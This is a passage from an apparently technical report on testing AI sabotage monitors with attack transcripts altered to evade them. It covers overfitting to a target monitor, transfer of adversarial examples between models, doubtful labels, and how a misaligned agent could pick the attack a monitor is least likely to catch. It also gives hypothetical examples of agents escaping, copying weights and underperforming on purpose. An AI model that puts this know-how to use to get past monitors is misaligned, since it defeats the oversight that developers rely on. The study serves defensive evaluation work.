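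Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2023) tested this on image recognition in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*. They measured each image's difficulty by the average error of many earlier models, then built test sets in which half the images were a random sample and half were the hardest of those held back. On one such set, made from CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs, a neural network scored 69.1%. Reweighting its accuracy in five difficulty bands to match the original mix predicted a score of 76.4%, and its actual score on that mix was 76.7%.

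The correction was less accurate when Mehrbakhsh and colleagues also forced the hard half to contain equal numbers of images from each class. For a simple network on pictures of clothing, it predicted a score of 78.8%, but the actual score was 75.0%. Balancing the classes had changed which images made up each band of difficulty. The researchers conclude that the original performance can't be recovered if someone has constructed the hard items in a special way and nobody can trace how this changed them.

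Altering attack samples until a monitor misses them is construction of this kind. Suppose a tester produces 1,000 variants of one sample, and the changes affect only the part of its difficulty specific to A. With noise included, A's measurements of the variants have a standard deviation of about 0.71, and the highest of the 1,000 will be about 2.3 units above their average. None of this increase will carry over to B, because the shared part never changed, whereas the earlier formula predicts that half of it, about 1.15 units, will. If the changes had affected only the shared part, the sample would be harder for B by the full amount of the real change, excluding noise.

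Testers can't tell from the variances of the original pool which of these has happened, so they have to measure it. The answer depends on which changes the search allows and how similar the monitors are, for example in their gradients, which describe how small changes to the input affect the output.

### A measure of overfitting

Samples are overfitted to a monitor if that monitor misses them more often than their general difficulty would predict. The amount of overfitting is

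overfitting = target monitor's miss rate − miss rate predicted without the target

To predict the target monitor's miss rate, testers estimate each sample's difficulty b from a panel of monitors that excludes the target. They estimate the target's ability θ from other samples that were not chosen or altered using the target. They then use the Rasch model to calculate the target's chance of missing each sample, and average these chances to get the predicted rate.

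For example, suppose 100 altered samples each have a difficulty of 0.5 according to the panel, and the target has an ability of 1. The model predicts that the target will miss 38% of them. If the target misses 80%, the overfitting is 42 percentage points. With 100 verdicts, the 80% has a standard error of about 4 points. Errors in θ and b add to this, but 42 points would be hard to explain by chance.

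Both exclusions are important. If the target monitor is on the panel, its own misses raise the estimated difficulties. If testers estimate its ability, θ, from the altered samples, the same misses lower that estimate. Either mistake raises the predicted miss rate and hides some of the overfitting.

Running the target monitor again on the selected samples shows how much of its miss rate was due to chance and how much to a lasting weakness. In the example where each monitor misses 20% of the pool, the target, A, missed all the selected samples on the first run and about 65% on the second. Since A and B are equally able, A's predicted miss rate is the same as B's, 44%. The overfitting on the first run was therefore 56 points, of which about 35 were noise and 21 were specific to A. Testers should report the miss rate from a new run as the main result, because the first run's rate is 100% by definition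 when the samples are chosen from the target's misses.

A further check is to calculate the same figure for monitors that weren't used to make the set, where it should be close to zero. If it is large for these held-out monitors too, the panel has probably underestimated how hard the samples are, and the problem isn't specific to the target.

### Choosing held-out monitors

A monitor is held out only if nobody used it to choose, alter or calibrate the samples. Even one vote in a large panel can matter. Suppose monitor A and three others read each sample, and testers keep the sample if fewer than two monitors catch it. When exactly one of the other three catches a sample, it stays only if A misses it, so A's vote can only lower its own catch rate on the final set. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, proved a general version of this for benchmarks that keep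 the questions few models can answer. On BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the penalty also applied when the same models answered in a different prompt format, so changing a monitor's prompt doesn't make it held out.

Relatives of the target are also poor choices, because testing only them would make the difficulty look more general than it is. Li found that when one line of models made up half of the panel, other models from that line, which had not voted, were at a modest disadvantage. With the earlier variances, if half of A's specific variance is shared by its whole family, a sample with a measured difficulty of 2 for A has an expected difficulty of 1.3 for a relative instead of 1.0.

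The held-out group should therefore include monitors from several families, some of them stronger than the target. Testers should choose these monitors before seeing any results. If testers drop samples because a held-out monitor caught them, that monitor is no longer held out, and they need a new one for the final measurement.

When few monitors are available, testers can hold out each one in turn. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, using questions about everyday life in Taiwan. From 2,665 questions, they kept the 1,696 that at least one of seven models got wrong. To check whether this was unfair to those seven, they repeated the selection with six models at a time and tested the one left out. The four middling models scored within 3 points of the six that made the selection. The two strongest scored 5 and 21 points higher, but they had also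 done better on the full set.

They then tested Qwen3.8-27B, which had played no part in the selection. Its accuracy fell 13.0 points, from 72.0% on the full set to 59.0% on the selected questions, while the average of the seven models fell 15.3 points, from 73.2% to 57.9%. Most of the added difficulty was therefore shared. But the filter was mild and kept nearly two-thirds of the questions. Keeping only the few that one model missed would probably have produced a larger gap.

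Within six weeks, 22 of the 108 models on the public leaderboard had beaten the best score in the original group. More capable models should do better on questions of the same difficulty, so this isn't evidence of overfitting.

### What happened to test sets built against a model

Language-understanding researchers built tests against particular models well before anyone did so for sabotage monitors. These tests can show whether the items stayed hard for other models, although answering questions is a different task from detecting sabotage.

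In *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019), the task was to decide whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it, or does neither. Paid writers saw the target model's prediction after each attempt and kept trying until they fooled it or ran out of attempts. Other people then checked the labels. The target was BERT in the first round and a group of RoBERTa models, which have a stronger design, in the second and third.

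| Round | Target's accuracy | Another model's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0% (BERT) | 47.6% (RoBERTa) |
| 2 | 19.3% (RoBERTa) | 32.6% (BERT) |
| 3 | 20.4% (RoBERTa) | 33.4% (BERT) |

Guessing would give 33%, so RoBERTa could answer some of the questions written to fool BERT. The later rounds were hard for both models, and BERT did no better than guessing on them. RoBERTa scored far below guessing because the writers kept only statements that one of a group of RoBERTa models had got wrong. These models differed only in their random seeds, and the writers faced a random one each time, so the low scores also show that the models shared weaknesses.

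In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) built three sets of reading questions, one against BiDAF (an older design), one against BERT and one against RoBERTa. A question entered a set only if the target model answered it wrongly, so each target began with no exactly correct answers. The researchers then retrained each target on the same data with a different random seed. The new copies correctly answered 11.6%, 18.9% and 16.1% of the test questions collected against their originals. This is a nearly pure case of regression to the mean, because only the seed differed. But the copies still failed on more than 80% of the questions, so luck explained only a small part of the difficulty.

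The next table shows how often models trained on ordinary questions gave exactly the right answer on each set.

| Model tested | Set built against BiDAF | Set built against BERT | Set built against RoBERTa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BiDAF | 11.6% | 8.6% | 8.3% |
| BERT | 46.4% | 24.4% | 17.3% |
| RoBERTa | 48.9% | 31.3% | 16.1% |

(BERT's 24.4% comes from a separate group of training runs, which explains why it differs from 18.9%.)

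The questions built against RoBERTa were almost as hard for BERT, so most of their difficulty was shared, at least between these two similar models. But each model did worse than the other on the questions built against it, which suggests that a small part of the difficulty was specific to the target. The questions built against BiDAF, the weakest model, were much easier for both stronger models. People also found the questions built against RoBERTa the hardest, getting 58.7% exactly right, compared with 62.6% of those built against BiDAF.

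Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) made a broader comparison in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, using 18 target models and four existing datasets. They trained many simple classifiers on each target's internal representation of the examples, removed the examples that most classifiers got right, and repeated the process. They only selected from existing examples and did not write or alter any.

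Filtering with a stronger target left examples that were harder for nearly every model. On one dataset where most models scored 80–90%, filtering with the strongest target left examples on which no model scored above 45%. But scores dropped more for models built on the same base as the target, and almost all of these models fell several places in the ranking. The order of the other models also changed with the choice of target. Some of this reordering is probably chance, because small differences can change the order of models whose scores are all between 35% and 45%.

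Phang and colleagues also tested newer models on Adversarial NLI. Most still did no better than guessing on the second and third rounds, but the largest DeBERTa models did better. The examples therefore stayed hard for many models that the people who wrote them never saw, but not for the strongest models.

*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) reports a much larger gap in ability, in a study of 11,990 multiple-choice questions from an exam for Ukrainian judges. A model can sometimes pick out the right answer without seeing the question, because the wrong options don't sound like real law. To remove such items, Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the options, in eight random orders, and dropped every item it got right at least five times. On the remaining 8,128 items, Haiku scored 20.4% without the question, below the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%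 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 49.3%. Most of the other models scored close to what they would get just from favouring certain answer positions, as they tend to do.

The items that remained after filtering were harder for GPT-5.6 as well as for Haiku. GPT-5.6 scored 78.9% on a sample of the rejected items and 51.5% on the remaining ones. The 51.5% may largely reflect its greater ability, which the overfitting measure accounts for, unlike a raw comparison of scores. There was also some sign that the filter selected for weaknesses specific to Haiku. Models that tended to choose the same options as Haiku lost more accuracy between the rejected and the remaining items, with a correlation of 0.58 across 11 models, excluding one that answered "A" almost every time.

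Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, used item response theory to track how such tests age. They fitted a two-parameter model to answers from people and from ten AI models, and gave each question a score called AdvScore:

AdvScore = μ / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ)

Here μ is a skilled person's predicted chance of answering correctly minus a skilled model's. The number δ measures how much the predicted chances vary among human experts and is meant to penalise ambiguous questions. The number κ rewards questions that separate strong from weak test-takers. A dataset with a positive average is harder for models than for people.

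| Dataset | μ | AdvScore |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AdvQA | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| TrickMe | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| FM2 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle | −0.12 | −0.21 |

TrickMe had the highest score in 2020 but declined sharply over the next four years, while FM2 and Bamboogle had negative scores from 2022 onward. AdvQA, which Sung and colleagues created themselves, declined least. However, the 2020 scores relied on just one AI model, so the early part of these trends is weak evidence.

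The penalty δ may also be too small for the ambiguous questions it is meant to penalize. If a question is so ambiguous that skill makes no difference, its discrimination is near zero. The model then predicts about the same chance of success for every expert, so δ is near zero too. The question still gets a low AdvScore, but only because μ is also near zero.

AdvScore compares people with AI models in general, so it can't show whether a question is unusually hard for one target. Replacing the skilled people with held-out monitors, and the skilled models with the target, would give a score much more like the overfitting measure.

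### When the labels become doubtful

Selecting the samples a monitor missed also selects for mislabelled ones, and the effect is stronger for better monitors. Suppose 20 of 1,000 "attack samples" are really benign. A monitor that catches 90% of the 980 real attacks misses 98 of them and correctly leaves the 20 benign transcripts unflagged, so mislabelled transcripts make up 20 of its 118 apparent misses, or 17%. For a monitor that catches 98% of real attacks, they make up about half.

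In older test sets, people agreed less about the examples that fooled stronger models. In the first round of Adversarial NLI, human checkers did not confirm the writer's label for about 38% of the statements that had fooled the model, and this rose to about 51% in later rounds, which used stronger models. Nie and colleagues left unconfirmed statements out of the test sets, and an expert who later examined some of the remaining statements found problems with only 3–4% of them. In *Beat the AI*, the share of questions that at least one of three other people could answer fell from 88% for the weakest target model to 83% for the strongest. Phang and colleagues also found that filtering with stronger models left examples on which people agreed less, but could not say whether these were mislabelled, ambiguous or just difficult.

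Better checking can remove plain mistakes, but it can't always settle a label that depends on intent. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute argue that this makes it hard to test classifiers of intentional misalignment, which judge whether an agent knowingly broke its rules. In one example, an agent notices that a library function doesn't make database queries safe, writes in its reasoning that this is a good opportunity to escape, and uses the function anyway. That sentence of reasoning makes the intent obvious, but anyone altering the transcript to get it past the classifier would start by removing it, and what remains could be an honest mistake. If the classifier then labels the transcript innocent, it isn't clear that the classifier is wrong.

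The researchers contrast this with monitors meant to prevent a specific harm, such as an agent copying a model's weights to an unprotected server. A program can check whether the copy was made, regardless of what the agent wrote about it. Testers can therefore look for samples in which the agent causes the harm and the monitor doesn't flag it. Some of these may still be borderline, but most should be clear cases of harm.

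Checking outcomes works better for some kinds of sabotage than for others. To detect deliberate underperformance, for example, testers may have to compare an agent's results over many runs. Another option is to keep only the samples that every expert in a group considers intentional. Those labels would be much more reliable, but the test would leave out the most ambiguous transcripts, so it couldn't show how well a classifier handles them.

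Difficulty estimates can help testers find doubtful labels. If a sample labeled as an attack is really benign, better monitors will usually be less likely to flag it, which gives it a negative discrimination. Testers should recheck the label of any sample with negative discrimination before deleting it.

### Average difficulty and the hardest samples

Even when the labels are correct and nobody has overfitted the samples, their average difficulty can make monitoring look safer than it is. The average applies to an attack drawn at random, but a misaligned agent could choose the attack it expects to be hardest to catch.

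Suppose the available attacks have an average difficulty of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the monitor's ability is 2. The table shows what happens if the agent always chooses the hardest attack available.

| Attacks to choose from | Expected difficulty of the hardest | Monitor's chance of catching it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0 | 84% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 61% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 38% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 23% |

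The average difficulty is 0 in every row. A developer who knew only that average would expect to catch 84% of attacks, no matter how many the agent could choose from.

A real agent probably wouldn't know exactly which attack is hardest to detect, so regression to the mean would help the developer. If the agent's forecasts correlate at 0.5 with the true difficulties, the attack that looks hardest out of 100 has an expected difficulty of about 1.25 instead of 2.5, and the monitor would catch it about 66% of the time. That correlation is plausible, since the saboteur's forecasts in the study by Shenoy and colleagues were about that accurate on a small set of transcripts.

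An agent that knows which monitor it faces can also exploit weaknesses specific to that monitor. If the shared part of an attack's difficulty has variance 0.5 and the monitor-specific part has variance 0.3, the hardest of 100 attacks for monitor A is about 2.2 units harder than average for A, but only about 1.4 units harder for a monitor B whose specific weaknesses are unrelated to A's. A second monitor is therefore most useful when its weaknesses differ from the first one's and the agent can't choose attacks against both.

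A panel's estimate of shared difficulty leaves out the difficulty specific to the deployed monitor, so it isn't enough to estimate this risk. Developers also need to know how often that monitor misses the samples that are hardest for it in particular. If an attack sample was altered against the deployed monitor, a high overfitting figure means the sample is weak evidence about other monitors. The sample still exposes a weakness in the deployed monitor, which is a reason to fix it.

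Testers who look for the hardest samples will again tend to overestimate their difficulty because of selection effects. If the true difficulties have a standard deviation of 1 and each estimate has a standard error of 0.57, as with 16 independent monitors, a sample with an estimated difficulty of 3 has an expected true difficulty of about 2.3. To avoid this, testers can find the hardest samples with one group of monitors and measure their difficulty with another. For the deployed monitor, they can choose the samples with one set of runs and calculate the miss rate from new runs.

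## When samples optimized against one model work on others

When testers alter attack samples until one monitor misses them, other monitors may start to miss them too. Researchers in image recognition have studied the same effect for over a decade. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that they could make neural networks misclassify images by changing the pixels in ways people could hardly see. They called the altered images adversarial examples. An adversarial example constructed using one model, the source, transfers if it also fools another model.

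### How often altered images fool other models

Szegedy and colleagues split 60,000 handwritten digits into two halves and trained networks on each. They then changed other digits just enough to fool one network. These digits fooled a second network, which had the same design but was trained on the other half, 5.9% of the time. Its error rate with random noise of about the same size was 2.4%. When they enlarged the changes from an average of 0.06 to 0.1, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, the changed digits fooled the second network 43% of the time, while its error rate with random noise was 2.7%.

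Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, compared five kinds of model on the same sort of digits. Neural networks trained on separate data misclassified at least 49% of each other's samples. Logistic regression models, which are much simpler, misclassified over 94%. When samples made for one kind of model were given to another, the result depended heavily on which kind received them. A decision tree misclassified 47–89%, depending on the source, and a neural network 0.8–38%. Some of that range arose because the changes were about a tenth as large when the source was a decision tree. A majority vote among all five models still misclassified 44% of the samples made for logistic regression, so a varied panel can share a weakness too.

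In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested photographs and much larger networks. They altered 100 photographs that five networks had all classified correctly. Samples made for one network fooled each of the others 61–95% of the time, compared with 14–33% for random noise of similar size. But when the researchers aimed for one particular wrong label out of 1,000, another network gave that label at most 4% of the time. Samples made for four networks at once got the chosen label from the fifth network 11–46% of the time.

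A monitor that either flags a transcript or doesn't can be wrong about an attack only by missing it. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) points out that, with only one possible error, trying to cause any error is the same as trying to cause a particular one. It is therefore hard to say which of Liu and colleagues' figures is the better guide for monitors. The 61–95% figure is probably too high, because a photograph could be given any of 999 wrong labels, while an attack sample has to look benign.

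### How much of a small step carries over

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out what transfer should depend on when the changes are small. A model's loss, L, measures how wrong its answer is. The gradient of the loss, ∇L, is the direction of change in the input that raises the loss fastest, and its length |∇L| is how fast the loss rises in that direction. The derivation has three steps:

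1. If someone changes an input by a small amount δ, model B's loss rises by about δ · ∇L_B. This is the change in each pixel times B's sensitivity to that pixel, added up over all pixels.
2. The step of length ε that raises model A's loss the most points along A's gradient, so δ = ε ∇L_A / |∇L_A|.
3. Putting this δ into the first formula gives the effect on B of a step made for A:

rise in B's loss ≈ ε |∇L_B| cos φ

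Here φ is the angle between the two gradients. A step along B's own gradient has an angle of zero and raises B's loss by ε |∇L_B|, so the cosine of φ is the fraction of that direct effect that carries over. Suppose ε is 0.1, B's gradient has a length of 8, and the cosine is 0.25. The transferred step raises B's loss by 0.2, a quarter of the 0.8 from a direct step. A cosine of zero leaves B's loss unchanged, and a negative cosine lowers it, which makes B's answer better.

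Samples can transfer better in one direction than the other, even though the cosine between the two models' gradients is the same both ways. If A's gradient has a length of only 2, a step of the same size optimized against B raises A's loss by 0.05. A model with a large gradient is therefore easier to fool with samples optimized against any model.

Demontis and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits and on software that detects malicious Android apps. Models whose gradients pointed in similar directions tended to be fooled by similar changes. A third factor was how much the source's loss would vary if someone retrained it on fresh data. If the loss varies a lot, the search may find a weakness specific to one training run. Simpler, smoother models vary less, and they made better sources than more complex models of the same type. The significance tests imply that the simpler models were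 better sources in at least nine of ten repetitions for every type tested.

The theory fits less well for large networks. Liu and colleagues found average cosines of only 0.01 to 0.04 between their five networks. That is above chance, since two unrelated directions in a standard-size photograph typically have a cosine of about ±0.003. But with cosines this small, the theory predicts that a transferred step should have only 1–4% of the direct effect, and most of their samples transferred.

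The size of the changes explains at least part of this. The changes that transferred were roughly 15 to 19 times as large as changes that were enough to fool the source network. With the smaller changes, the other networks still classified 84–100% of the photographs correctly. Making the changes much larger compensates for some of the poor alignment. It also takes them far beyond where the straight-line approximation holds, so the cosine at the starting point may no longer matter much.

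Over longer distances, transfer seems to depend on where each model's answer changes. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues measured this on digits in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017). They had to move a digit 1.64 units on average to fool the source network, and a second network's answer changed on average only 0.32 units away from that point. Moving a digit about 20% further than needed to fool the source would therefore often fool both. They also found about 44 mutually perpendicular directions that fooled one simple network, and about 25 of these also fooled another. For two convolutional networks, a design better suited to images, only about 2 of 15 directions worked on both.

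These results suggest that testers should record the source monitor's suspicion score for each altered sample, as well as whether it missed the sample. A score just below the threshold is weaker evidence that other monitors will also miss the sample than a score far below it.

### Why the calculation fits text poorly

The derivation assumes that changes to the input can be arbitrarily small. That works for images, where a tester can make a pixel 1% brighter, but words can't be changed by degrees like this. Even the smallest possible edit to a transcript may be too large for the straight-line approximation, and most edits have no gradient to follow. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) describes how this has changed the research. Automated methods could nearly always break an undefended image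 model, but they are much weaker against language models, where people still do better by hand.

The second problem is that an edit can change what a transcript means. In the image experiments, the changes were small enough that a picture of a dog still showed a dog, so the label stayed correct. But a short edit to a transcript can remove the sabotage altogether. In the billing example, if one changed word made the agent switch the login log on instead of off, a monitor would have nothing to catch. Schwinn and colleagues note that measures such as edit distance, which counts changed characters or words, do not capture meaning, so someone has to judge the result. They were writing about models' outputs, but the same is true of edited transcripts.

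In the Android experiment, the detectors saw each app as a list of yes-or-no features, so the changes were discrete. The researchers allowed only additions, which kept the malware working, and measured misses at a false-positive rate of 0.5%. The main findings held up, except that random forests, which combine many decision trees, were much more robust than they had been on digits. This is probably because an attack that changes only a few features doesn't reach most of the trees. How well a weakness transfers can therefore depend on which changes the search allows.

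Testers can still measure something like the cosine for text. Suppose four edits that leave the sabotage intact change monitor A's suspicion score by −2, 0, −1 and +1, and monitor B's by −1, 0, −2 and +1. Multiplying each pair of changes and adding the results gives 5. Dividing that by the product of the two vectors' lengths (√6 each) gives a cosine of 0.83, so the monitors respond to these edits in similar ways. A real comparison would need many more edits, several runs of each monitor to average out noise, and a person to confirm that every edited transcript is still an attack.

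### Three explanations for shared weaknesses

One explanation is that models learn the same features from their data, including some that people don't notice. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested this with an ingenious experiment:

1. They altered each training photograph slightly until a standard network gave it a particular wrong label. A dog might become a "cat".
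2. They relabelled the photograph to match the network's mistake. To a person, it was simply a mislabelled dog.
3. They trained a new network on nothing but these photographs.
4. They tested the new network on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

Everything a person could see in the training set pointed to the wrong answer, but the new network still got 43.7% of the ordinary photographs right, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten categories. The tiny changes must have contained patterns that really help to identify cats. If most networks learn these patterns, changing them will fool most networks. Ilyas and colleagues also trained five network designs on the relabelled photographs. Samples optimized against the source model most often fooled the designs that learned the most from these photographs, though the comparison covers only five designs.

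A second explanation is that the models had similar designs or training. Szegedy and colleagues' digit experiments support the training explanation. With the larger changes, two networks with different designs, trained on the same half of the data, misclassified 96–98% of each other's samples. Networks trained on different halves misclassified 22–50% of each other's samples.

The evidence about design is weaker. Three of Liu and colleagues' networks were versions of the same design, ResNet, but samples didn't reliably transfer better between ResNets than between a ResNet and either of the other two networks. In one test, though, when the same altered photograph fooled two ResNets, they gave the same wrong label 24–35% of the time, compared with 13–21% for other pairs. When two monitors miss the same sample, it may similarly be worth comparing their written explanations, since they could be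 missing it for different reasons.

The third explanation, an overfitted source, predicts little transfer, because the search finds a quirk that even a retrained copy of the source might not have. On one photograph, Liu and colleagues found a small pocket of wrong answers close to the original image for one network and none for the other four. Ilyas and colleagues also cite work by Preetum Nakkiran, who deliberately built adversarial examples that did not transfer. Networks could not learn anything useful from them, as the shared-features explanation would predict.

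More recent work has not settled the matter. The title of *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) gives a different cause: superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap. If so, transfer between two networks would presumably depend on whether their features overlap in similar ways, which could come from either the data or the training.

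The table shows what each of the three explanations predicts for monitors.

| Explanation | Retrained copy of the source | Same family | Different family |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared features of the data | High transfer | High transfer | High transfer if the training data are similar |
| Similar design or training | High transfer | High transfer | Low transfer |
| Overfitted source | Low transfer | Low transfer | Low transfer |

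When altered attacks evade a monitor, the effect can be partly specific to that monitor and partly shared with others. Suppose four monitors each miss 20% of a set of attacks. After someone alters the attacks to evade the first, it misses 95%, a retrained copy of it misses 80%, another model from its family misses 60%, and a model from a different family misses 40%. Of the 75-point rise in the first monitor's miss rate, 15 points are then specific to one training run, 20 to one model, and 20 to the family, while the other 20 are shared more widely.

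A result like this would be stronger evidence about model families than about training data. Language models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, so even a monitor from a different family isn't an independent check on what models learn from that text.

### Reading a transfer table

A transfer table shows how often each monitor misses samples optimized against each of the others. In this invented example, all three monitors have a false-positive rate of 1%. The figures in brackets show how much the log-odds of a miss rose, in logits, compared with the unaltered samples.

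| Samples | Weak monitor | Strong monitor 1 | Strong monitor 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered | 50% | 20% | 15% |
| Made for the weak monitor | 95% (+2.9) | 30% (+0.5) | 20% (+0.3) |
| Made for strong monitor 1 | 80% (+1.4) | 90% (+3.6) | 50% (+1.7) |
| Made for strong monitor 2 | 75% (+1.1) | 55% (+1.6) | 90% (+3.9) |

The figures on the diagonal, such as 95% for the weak monitor on its own samples, mostly measure how well the search worked, and they include some luck unless the tester reruns the monitor. The off-diagonal figures measure transfer.

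In the first row, optimizing samples against strong monitor 1 increased their difficulty more for strong monitor 2 (+1.7 logits) than for the weak monitor (+1.4). The weak monitor misses more of the altered samples (80%, compared with 50% for strong monitor 2), but it already missed half of them before they were altered.

In Szegedy and colleagues' results, for example, the weakest classifier misclassified 21.1% of the digits altered to fool one of the neural networks. It had misclassified 21.2% of the same digits before they were altered, so there was no transfer, although the 21.1% alone would look like moderate transfer. Some researchers, including Liu and colleagues, avoid this problem by using only inputs that every model originally classified correctly. For monitors, that would mean dropping the attacks that were already hard to detect, so it is better to keep them and report the first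 row.

In the table, samples made for strong monitor 1 are 1.4 logits harder for the weak monitor, but samples made for the weak monitor are only 0.5 logits harder for strong monitor 1. We would expect this if the search against the weak monitor can succeed by exploiting mistakes that strong monitors don't make. Evading a strong monitor probably also takes larger changes, which are more likely to affect other monitors too. With 100 samples in each row, the 5-point rise for strong monitor 2 on the weak monitor's samples could easily be noise.

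Some image results seem to show the opposite. Samples made for Szegedy and colleagues' weakest classifier fooled two neural networks 47–48% of the time, far more often than the networks' samples fooled each other, but the changes were more than twice as large. Demontis and colleagues made a fairer comparison between simple and complex models of similar accuracy, and samples made for the simple models still transferred better. However, a weak model isn't necessarily a simple one. A small language model that makes a poor monitor isn't necessarily smooth in the relevant sense, so these results don't show that samples made for small monitors will transfer well.

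For language-model monitors, the measured share of samples that transfer ranges from almost none to most. *Agent-as-a-Proxy* (Kantarcioglu, 2026) reports miss rates from 5.1% to 82.9% across eleven monitors. In *Screwtape* (Kozhevnikov and Tracy, 2026), 17 of 35 samples also passed a held-out monitor, though human review confirmed only 6 of the 17 as valid.

### A shared weakness or too little evidence

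If both strong monitors miss an altered sample that they used to catch, the transcript may still contain clear evidence of sabotage that both overlook. Or the alterations may have removed the evidence, so that honest agents would produce much the same transcript. An IRT model would give the sample a high difficulty b in either case, and adding more monitors of the same kind wouldn't help show which had happened.

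Adversarial images are an extreme case of a weakness that models share. Several networks misclassify a picture of a dog that anyone can recognize. A researcher who had only the networks might conclude that the picture was too ambiguous to classify. They would need a different kind of observer to show that it contained enough evidence to identify the dog.

Ilyas and colleagues' networks learned from patterns that people can't see, so a transcript in which people find nothing may still contain signs that they missed. What people find may also depend on what they are asked. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer would give to an adversarial image. They did much better than chance on most of the images, although they would presumably have given different answers if asked what the pictures showed.

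Adversarial examples may not transfer between models that rely on different evidence. Tramèr and colleagues trained two models to tell 3s from 7s: a linear model, which could only add up evidence from separate pixels, and a quadratic model, which could also use pairs of pixels. More than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between them. They then added a mark to two central pixels, whose values had the same sign in every 7 and opposite signs in every 3. The linear model couldn't use this mark, but the quadratic model came to rely on it. Small changes could still fool either model, but neither model's adversarial examples now fooled the other, so the images that fooled one model still contained enough evidence for the other to classify them correctly.

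A rough calculation shows how much it helps to add an observer unlike the existing monitors. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a transcript contains enough evidence to catch the sabotage. If it does, there is a 50% chance that ten closely related monitors share a weakness and all miss the sabotage. If it doesn't, all ten miss the sabotage, assuming no false positives.

| Who has missed the sample | Chance that it contains enough evidence |
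| --- | --- |
| Nobody has read it yet | 50% |
| Ten related monitors | 33% |
| Eleven related monitors | 33% |
| Ten related monitors and one unlike observer | 20% |
| Ten related monitors and three unlike observers | 6% |

In this example, each unlike observer has an independent 50% chance of missing the evidence if it is there. Weaker observers add less. If a human auditor would miss the evidence 80% of the time, then that auditor finding nothing lowers the chance that it is there only from 33% to 29%. This is a concern because the human auditors did poorly in the study by Shenoy and colleagues.

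A catch is much stronger evidence than a miss, because if one observer can reliably tell the altered samples from similar honest transcripts, the samples must contain evidence of sabotage, even if many monitors missed it. The honest transcripts should include some that the tester edited in the same style, because otherwise the observer might be detecting the editing instead of the sabotage. All the observers should read the same record, because the agent's private reasoning may contain evidence that the rest of the transcript lacks.

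Testers can combine these checks:

| Who catches the sample | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- |
| Other monitors, but not the source | A weakness specific to the source |
| People, but none of the monitors | A weakness that the monitors share |
| Monitors or people, but only after someone points out the relevant step | The evidence is there but hard to find |
| Nobody, even after someone points it out | There is little evidence, or nobody has the knowledge to recognise it |

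Pointing out a step can make an observer suspicious of it even when it is harmless, so testers should also point out harmless steps in honest transcripts and check how often observers flag them.

The right remedy depends on why the samples work on other models. If the monitors share a weakness, the developer can retrain them, change their instructions or add a different kind of monitor. None of these will help if the transcript contains too little evidence of sabotage. The developer then has to record more of what the agent does, or limit what it can do without permission.
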